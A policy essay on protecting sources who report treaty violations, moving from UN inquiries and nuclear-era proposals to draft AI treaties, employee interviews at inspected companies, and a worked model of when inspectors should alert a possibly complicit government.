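UN commissions of inquiry have the most experience working without access to the country they are investigating. The commission on North Korea, led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby, began in 2013, and the government refused to let it in. It heard more than 80 witnesses and experts at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and held about 240 confidential interviews with people who feared for themselves or for relatives at home. It compared their descriptions of prison camps with satellite images. In 2014 it concluded that the state had committed crimes against humanity.

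Satellite imagery and testimony complement each other. An image can show a fence and forty huts, and a former guard can explain who lived in the huts. If the guard draws a map before he sees the image, and the map matches it, investigators have good reason to believe him about other things. They can then cite the image in public without mentioning him.

The method is weaker on recent events and on decisions at the top, because the journey out may take years and most people who escape did not hold senior posts. A UN mission on Myanmar interviewed 875 victims and eyewitnesses in 2017 and 2018 without entering the country, and its conclusions about the army's attacks on villages were detailed and well supported. It had to rely much more on the pattern of the attacks and the army's chain of command to infer what the generals had ordered.

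Governments also attack the credibility of witnesses they can identify. Shin Dong-hyuk, who escaped from North Korea and became famous for his account of growing up in a prison camp, testified in public to Kirby's commission. In October 2014 North Korea released a video in which his father, who was still in the country, contradicted him. The following January, Shin admitted that parts of his published story were wrong, including where some of the events had happened. North Korea then claimed that the commission's whole report was false. Kirby replied that Shin was only one of many witnesses.

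Kirby had a good answer because his case did not depend on one man's testimony. But the episode shows that moving a source abroad protects only the source. This man's father could not refuse to appear in the video. Before an exile testifies openly, investigators should ask whom the government can still reach, and whether another witness with fewer relatives there can say the same thing.

People who cooperate with the UN on human rights have a right not to suffer for it. ISHR (2026), an organisation that supports human rights defenders, derives this right from the freedoms of expression, association, assembly and movement, and some UN treaties state it explicitly. The Secretary-General reports on reprisals every year. The report published in 2023 covered almost 220 people and 25 organisations in 40 states who had faced threats or retaliation over the previous year.

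These figures don't show how dangerous cooperation is, because nobody knows how many people cooperated, and the report includes only cases that reached the UN and that the UN thought safe to describe. A country where nobody dares to contact the UN will produce no cases. These cases also involve people who went to many different UN bodies, mostly about human rights. A weapons engineer who disclosed a state secret would probably face more serious charges than most of them.

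### A right to report one's own government

Some scientists and lawyers have argued for decades that arms treaties should protect such engineers. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a role for citizens in inspection in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023). In the 1950s the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a clause for a revised UN Charter that would have required anyone who knew of a violation to report it to a UN inspection service. The clause would also have forbidden states to penalise people for reporting, and provided for rewards and for asylum for them and their families.

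*Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) makes the best-known case for having citizens report treaty violations. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project during the war, thought technical inspection would never be reliable enough for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, because a state that hid even a few could blackmail everyone else. He therefore wanted the treaty to make reporting a right and a duty, and to require each member state to write that duty into its own law. Citizens could then lawfully report a hidden weapon to the inspectors, and might be committing a crime if they kept quiet about it.

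Dieter Deiseroth, a German judge who wrote about whistleblowing, developed the legal side of this proposal around 2000. He argued that people should be able to report a suspected breach directly to the treaty organisation, and that states should have to protect them from prosecution and dismissal. States would have to change their secrecy and employment laws in advance. Otherwise, a scientist who had signed a secrecy agreement might not learn whether it covered the breach until a court decided, after her arrest.

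Rotblat cited a 1958 opinion poll to show that people would use such a right. In all six countries surveyed, at least half of respondents said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Overall, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would, compared with 69% of other respondents. But scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the sample, and all six countries were democracies. The question was also hypothetical, and people who sincerely said they would report their government might decide not to out of concern for their children.

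One objection is that governments treat such reports as treason. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre in Dimona, described its secret weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a secret trial and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of those years in solitary confinement, according to The Online Citizen's *The man who told the truth the world already knew* (2026), an opinion article sympathetic to him. Israel released him in 2004 but has not let him leave the country.

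Vanunu's case is an imperfect test of the proposal. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a breach of it, and he went to a newspaper instead of an inspectorate. A Rotblat clause would not have covered him. But the case shows how far a democracy with working courts may go to punish someone who reveals a weapons programme.

Ordinary citizens may run a similar risk even without access to secrets. According to a summary by the FAS, a group founded by American atomic scientists, a report by JASON, a panel that advises the US government on science, was enthusiastic about what people can observe with cheap sensors and public data. But the report warned that a government might treat their activities as espionage.

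A treaty clause would change the written law, but the accused government would still run the courts and could find a charge that the clause doesn't cover. Suppose a technician reports a hidden uranium plant beneath an air base. To tell the inspectors where it is, she has to describe the base, whose layout is a legitimate military secret. Prosecutors could leave the uranium out of the indictment and charge her with revealing the layout. The clause would have to protect everything a person reasonably needs to disclose to report a breach, and many defence ministries would resist that.

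Rotblat accepted the common view that citizens' reporting was likely to fail in dictatorships, but thought a treaty could make it more likely to succeed. Under the treaty, a country such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq could join and accept monitoring offices that its citizens could walk into, or stay out and face sanctions. He gave too little weight to a third option, which North Korea took when it joined a treaty and then refused a crucial inspection. The authorities in a police state could also easily photograph people visiting a monitoring office in the capital.

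The clause could still help a source who manages to leave. If other members had promised asylum, as Clark and Sohn suggested, she would know before she left that another member would take her in. Foreign courts would also have a clear reason not to extradite her. And if her government punished her anyway, that would break the treaty, so the other members could object without first proving that the hidden plant existed.

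Governments could also submit false reports, either flooding the inspectors with invented tips to discredit the system or using one to start a crisis with a rival. Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports and penalised deliberate lies, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that many insiders will report only if they can hide their identities. Confidential reporting is a reasonable compromise, though it requires sources to trust the inspectorate, and some people won't after Iran's allegations in 2025.

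States have shown little interest in taking the risk. The panel thinks many governments are happy to give the IAEA information about countries they distrust, but don't want to help their own citizens report on them. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Protecting Whistleblowers* says campaigners included protected citizen reporting in a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which governments discussed at a UN meeting in Geneva in 2013. When states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, some researchers proposed a clause named after Rotblat. The negotiators left it out, although the nuclear-armed states had stayed away and those taking part had no nuclear weapons to hide.

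## Following up a report under an AI treaty

There is no AI treaty and no inspectorate to enforce one. The closest thing so far is a planned hotline. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was still not working in mid-November. The channel is also meant for governments, so an engineer who saw a breach could not use it.

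Plans for handling confidential reports therefore exist only in draft texts and research papers. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. They offer the text as an illustration and expect negotiators to change it.

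### What the draft promises a source

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A technical body would run the checks under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

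Article X would protect anyone who in good faith gives the technical body or a member state credible information about a breach, such as an undeclared data centre. It would cover officials and suppliers as well as employees, along with their families. Sources could report confidentially or anonymously. Member states would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal and imprisonment, and no confidentiality agreement could stop a source from reporting. States would also have to offer sources and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Punishing a source or leaking a source's name would break the treaty, and the council could respond by calling for sanctions.

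Scher and colleagues propose protection for informants similar to what Rotblat and Deiseroth wanted for nuclear treaties. They included it because nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from her own government. They note that states may need to amend or supplement the 1951 Refugee Convention so that reporting an AI breach clearly qualifies someone for asylum.

There are American precedents for taking people in. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. But the United States wanted what those people knew. An electrician who has already told inspectors everything she knows has less to offer a host country, so a binding duty to grant asylum matters more to her than to a chief scientist.

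The draft cancels contract terms that would silence a source but doesn't mention official secrecy laws. A government might therefore still prosecute the source for revealing a military site, as it could under Rotblat's proposal. Negotiators could close this gap by naming secrecy laws in the text.

### What the accused government would learn

Under Article X, the technical body and member states may disclose a source's identity "only when strictly necessary and with protective measures in place". The article doesn't specify who decides when disclosure is necessary. A later paragraph requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered.

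These two clauses conflict if a Chinese engineer reports an undeclared data centre in China. One requires the technical body to protect her, and the other requires it to send her report to Beijing. An American engineer would have the same problem with Washington. A lawyer might argue that her name is not part of the information the two governments must receive, but the draft doesn't settle this. Even without her name, the report's content could expose her by inference, as the ministry's records did in the example of the sixty employees.

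The rule on sharing everything lets both countries check compliance for themselves, which Scher and colleagues expect them to insist on. A technical body that could withhold files could also hide a breach. But most of what the two governments need for these checks is in declarations, sensor readings and inspection results, not in reports from informants.

The negotiators could agree that a report about a council member would not go to that member. With only two members on the council, though, the report would go to the accused government's main rival, and the engineer who made it would look like a spy. It would be safer for a small unit with no American or Chinese staff to hold the report until inspectors had checked it. The two governments might reject this, because each would have to trust the unit.

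If the report looks credible, the council can call a challenge inspection. The council decides by consensus, and nothing in the draft stops an accused member from taking part in the decision. The United States and China could therefore each block any inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, challenge inspections go ahead by default.

A veto would not fully protect a cheating government. The draft allows member states to take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes, if they have credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. A government might therefore accept an inspection rather than risk an attack. But the accusing state would have to persuade others that its evidence was credible, which might mean revealing what the source had told it.

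The draft's dispute procedure would also warn the accused. A state that raises a concern must notify the state it suspects, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide clarification. Article X appears to let a state request a challenge inspection without going through this procedure first, so a state acting on a confidential report should use Article X instead.

Article IX lets the United States and China interview researchers, but the researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Misconduct is a fair concern, because an American interviewer might try to recruit a Chinese engineer or extract trade secrets. But few engineers would accuse their government in front of one of its officials, and in Iraq scientists didn't feel free to talk even when no officials were present. An observer could perhaps watch through a window without hearing the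 conversation, if both sides agreed on the questions beforehand.

### A majority instead of consensus

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, has a related draft treaty. Its provisions on reports and inspections, in Article X, differ in a few important ways.

| Rule | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a challenge inspection | Consensus of the council | Majority of the council |
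| Choosing inspectors | The accused and the requesting state must both approve them | The same, but inspectors must be the treaty body's own officials |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the call | The same |
| Limit for each country | 20 inspections a year | The same |
| Disclosing a source's identity | Only when strictly necessary | The same |
| Unfiltered information for the United States and China | Required | Not in this article |

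With only two council members, a majority vote still requires both to agree. On a council of five, the accused state would need two allies to block an inspection. That would help a source whose government has few allies, but great powers might refuse to join a treaty that let others outvote them.

Under both drafts, the accused state could still obstruct an inspection by rejecting the inspectors. The treaty body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which suggests that states would approve them in advance, but neither article specifies whether a state could withdraw its approval after an inspection had been called. The treaty should let states reject inspectors only when the list is drawn up, and require them to leave enough for a full team.

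### Visits that every employee makes

A source also needs a safe way to reach the inspectors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that standard tools for secure communication don't protect people whose computers may be compromised or whose desks may be on camera. They propose that inspectors secure a building near the company's offices, and that the company regularly send relevant employees there. A visit then wouldn't suggest that an employee had anything to report.

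Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that those who talked didn't stand out. With two 20-minute visits a year each, 300 employees would take up 200 hours a year, which a few inspectors could manage. But a source who needed three hours to explain what she knew would need nine visits over more than four years. She would do better to use her first visit to tell the inspectors where to look, or to arrange a longer meeting abroad.

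The company and the inspectors would agree in advance on a narrow set of questions. If an inspector pressed an employee for trade secrets, the employee could tell the company. But the company could also find out which questions the inspectors were asking. If the inspectors suddenly asked everyone about one warehouse, the company would know that somebody had mentioned it. The inspectors therefore need a fixed list of questions that covers undeclared sites, and they should use it both before and after they receive a report.

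Some employees may have seen a breach without realising it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting an employee read the parts of the company's declaration that concern her work. A representative of each side would stay in the room but would not be able to see her screen. If the declaration lists 4,000 chips in a hall where she maintains 6,000, she could tell the inspectors on her next visit.

Besides researchers, the people who would know about an undeclared data centre include builders, guards, maintenance crews, suppliers of chips and power, and finance and legal staff, according to Baker and colleagues. Meeting all of them is impractical. TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has about 100,000 employees, and a single 20-minute visit from each would take more than 33,000 hours.

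Somebody therefore has to choose which employees visit, and a company could leave out the people it worries about. Inspectors could compare its list with scientific publications, social media and the usual number of staff for such work. Employees who visit could also report that a colleague is missing.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that regular meetings with employees depend on the inspected state's cooperation, and that a state might staff a secret project only with loyal people who would all lie. A government would be unlikely to send staff from a hidden data centre to these meetings, since that would reveal that the centre exists. The meetings are therefore most useful for checking declared companies and their suppliers. They might still reveal a hidden project indirectly, for example if a cooling engineer from a declared company has spent six months at an undeclared site.

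### Warrants, rewards and a shrinking workforce

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether people are doing banned AI research. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects.

One of the 28 is an international search warrant. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve a search of someone's property, files or computers. Scher suggests giving only short notice, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, to keep domestic officials from warning the target. A judge could consider a source's report in private, while a council would have to discuss it among governments. But the judge, like those at the ICC, would have no police to force entry if the host government refused it.

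Scher also suggests paying sources. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards could attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues would pay only after investigators had independently confirmed an allegation. An AI treaty might not produce any fines to share, and governments may object to foreigners paying their citizens to report on them. A sudden large payment can also expose a source, unless she receives it after moving abroad.

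Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Future projects may have fewer people who could report on them. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the work of AI research, and argues that a secret project might then need only computing power.

The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting it, to take an invented figure, and decided independently, the probability of at least one report would be 95% with 300 people, 26% with 30, and below 10% with ten. The true probabilities could be much lower, because a government would choose the people least likely to talk.

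Automation would also make reporting more dangerous by reducing the number of people involved, because a government can watch 30 people more easily than 300. Inspectors would receive fewer reports and find it harder to use them without exposing the source.

Some people would still have to build, power and guard a large data centre. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training AI systems to report violations themselves. A cheating state could remove this behaviour, but the person who removed it could then report the cheating.

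Small projects are a harder problem. Scher cites a finding that around half the innovations behind two well-known AI models needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips fit in one server, and perhaps only two people would know what the server was for.

### A report of an undeclared data centre

Suppose an electrician tells an AI inspectorate that a building registered as a cold store contains 2,000 H100s. She saw them when she helped connect a new transformer in May. The chips alone would use up to 1.4 megawatts of electricity. According to figures in Scher and colleagues' draft, they could reach the limit for a training run in about six days. The accused state would also have six days before it had to let inspectors in, with five days to clarify the matter and another 24 hours to open the site.

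A company may be hiding the chips from its government, or the government may be running the project. The electrician probably can't tell which, since the racks would look the same either way.

The government plausibly doesn't know. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Companies can also buy chips illegally. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so 2,000 could easily go unnoticed.

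If the company is deceiving its government, the case resembles OLAF's investigations of contractors. The police can enter the building the same day, seize the chips and obtain the electricity bills. The government may still hesitate, because the draft makes each state responsible for ensuring that large clusters on its territory are in declared facilities. The company's breach would embarrass the government too. The treaty could reduce this reluctance by not penalising a state that promptly helps uncover a company's breach.

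If the government is running the project, it could respond to a request by calling the cold store a military site and moving the chips. It would also know which contractor had installed the transformer and could question its electricians.

Inspectors can look for clues before they contact anyone in the government. For example, they might start with a 20% probability that the government is involved, and then see soldiers guarding the gate in satellite images. If they think soldiers are four times as likely at a government project as at a company's, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%.

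### When to tell the government

The inspectors can notify the government or check the report independently, using satellite images, chip sales records and interviews with former employees abroad. The table uses invented numbers to show how the choice works. A confirmed finding counts as 1, and exposing the source counts as −2. "Complicit" means the government is involved in the breach.

| Option | If the government is honest | If the government is complicit | Value if honest | Value if complicit |
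|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the government | Confirms the report with probability 0.8 | Confirms it with probability 0.05; exposes the source with probability 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 − (0.5 × 2) = −0.95 |
| Check independently | Confirms the report with probability 0.4 | Confirms it with probability 0.4; exposes the source with probability 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 − (0.05 × 2) = 0.3 |

Let *p* be the probability that the government is complicit. The expected value of notifying it is 0.8(1 − *p*) − 0.95*p*, or 0.8 − 1.75*p*. The expected value of checking independently is 0.4(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, or 0.4 − 0.1*p*. The two are equal when 0.4 = 1.65*p*, which makes *p* about 0.24.

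With these numbers, the inspectors should notify the government if they think the probability of complicity is below 24%, and check independently if it is higher. The soldiers at the gate raised the probability from 20% to 50%, so the inspectors should now check independently instead of notifying the government.

The threshold depends heavily on how much weight the inspectors give to the source's safety. If they set the harm of exposing her at *c*, the threshold is 0.4 ÷ (0.75 + 0.45*c*).

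| Cost of exposing the source, if a confirmed finding is worth 1 | Notify the government only if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.08 |

Inspectors should not notify a government that is probably complicit, even if they ignore the harm to the source, because the government is unlikely to confirm the report. If they give that harm a weight of 10, which might be reasonable if the source faced execution, an 8% chance of complicity is enough to rule out notification. If the chance of complicity were above 80%, even an independent check would do more harm than good, and the inspectors should drop the lead for now.

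When inspectors weigh the harm of exposing a source, they should include the effect on other potential sources, who may stay silent if they hear that someone was caught. Inspectors can also give this harm too much weight. If the data centre could cause a catastrophe, confirming the report may matter much more than in an ordinary fraud case, so the harm of exposure matters less by comparison. The source may disagree with the inspectors about that trade-off, and they should tell her about it before they act.

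The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If only a few electricians had been inside the building and notification exposed the source with probability 0.9, the threshold would fall to 0.16. If independent checks succeeded only 20% of the time, it would rise to 0.36. Checks could be this unreliable for a small cluster. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding 10,000 chips, somewhat useful for 1,000, and not useful for 100. They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification at all three sizes. With small clusters, inspectors may therefore depend most on a source and be least able to check her story from outside.

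The calculation also assumes that the inspectors must choose one option, but they could check independently first and notify the government only if the check fails. At a 10% probability of complicity, this would be worth about 0.77, compared with 0.63 for notifying the government immediately. The 0.77 figure assumes that the delay does no harm. With chips that could finish a banned training run in six days, a check that takes three months may come far too late.

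Inspectors from different countries will disagree about *p*, especially when the accused government is an ally or rival of their own. The inspectorate should therefore agree on a threshold before it receives any reports and apply the same threshold to every country. It should also keep its estimates secret, because a leaked estimate that a government was probably cheating could start a diplomatic crisis before anyone had checked the building.

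### Which safeguards carry over

Existing bodies have safeguards that would suit one version of the electrician's case but could be useless or dangerous in the other.

| Safeguard | A company is deceiving its government | The government is running the project |
|---|---|---|
| Entering with national police, as OLAF can | Works if the police are honest | Fails, and warns the people responsible |
| Excluding a company from contracts, as the EU and UN do | Could work by cutting off its supply of chips | Fails if the state supplies the chips |
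| Securing evidence before the accused hears about the case, as OIOS does inside the UN | Works for records held by others | Works only for evidence outside the state's control |
| Asking the state to protect a witness, as the ICC does | Works if her name doesn't reach the company | Dangerous |
| Moving a witness abroad, as the ICC does | Rarely necessary | Often necessary before any request |
| Referring the case to national prosecutors | Works | Fails |

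If a company is responsible, an AI inspectorate could copy much of OLAF's practice, including bypassing an authority with ties to the suspect. For example, an electricity regulator may be safer to approach than the ministry that licensed the company's other data centres, and the regulator could ask for the bills of every large customer in the district.

If the government is responsible, the inspectors should look for evidence abroad first. Chip manufacturers may have records of who bought the 2,000 chips, and a former employee may have left the country. But this evidence may not show what the chips are doing. To find that out, the inspectors have to enter the building.

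The treaty could make it harder to tell which inspections followed a confidential report. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, because they use as much electricity as large data centres and could be converted to hide one. An inspectorate could choose sites at random from a list of all heavy electricity users, including cold stores, and add the sites that sources had reported. If it inspected 20 sites in a country each year and five of those inspections followed reports, there would be a 25% chance that any particular inspection had followed one.

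The current draft doesn't allow challenge inspections for this purpose, because each one requires credible information about dangerous activity. States would have to accept random visits as well, including some to companies that have nothing to do with AI. The electrician would have to wait until her building could plausibly be picked at random. If the list covered 200 sites and the inspectors visited 15 at random each year, hers would be picked about once every 13 years on average. The inspectors could add her building to next month's visits instead of waiting, but if she was the only outsider who had seen the chips, they should help her leave the country first.
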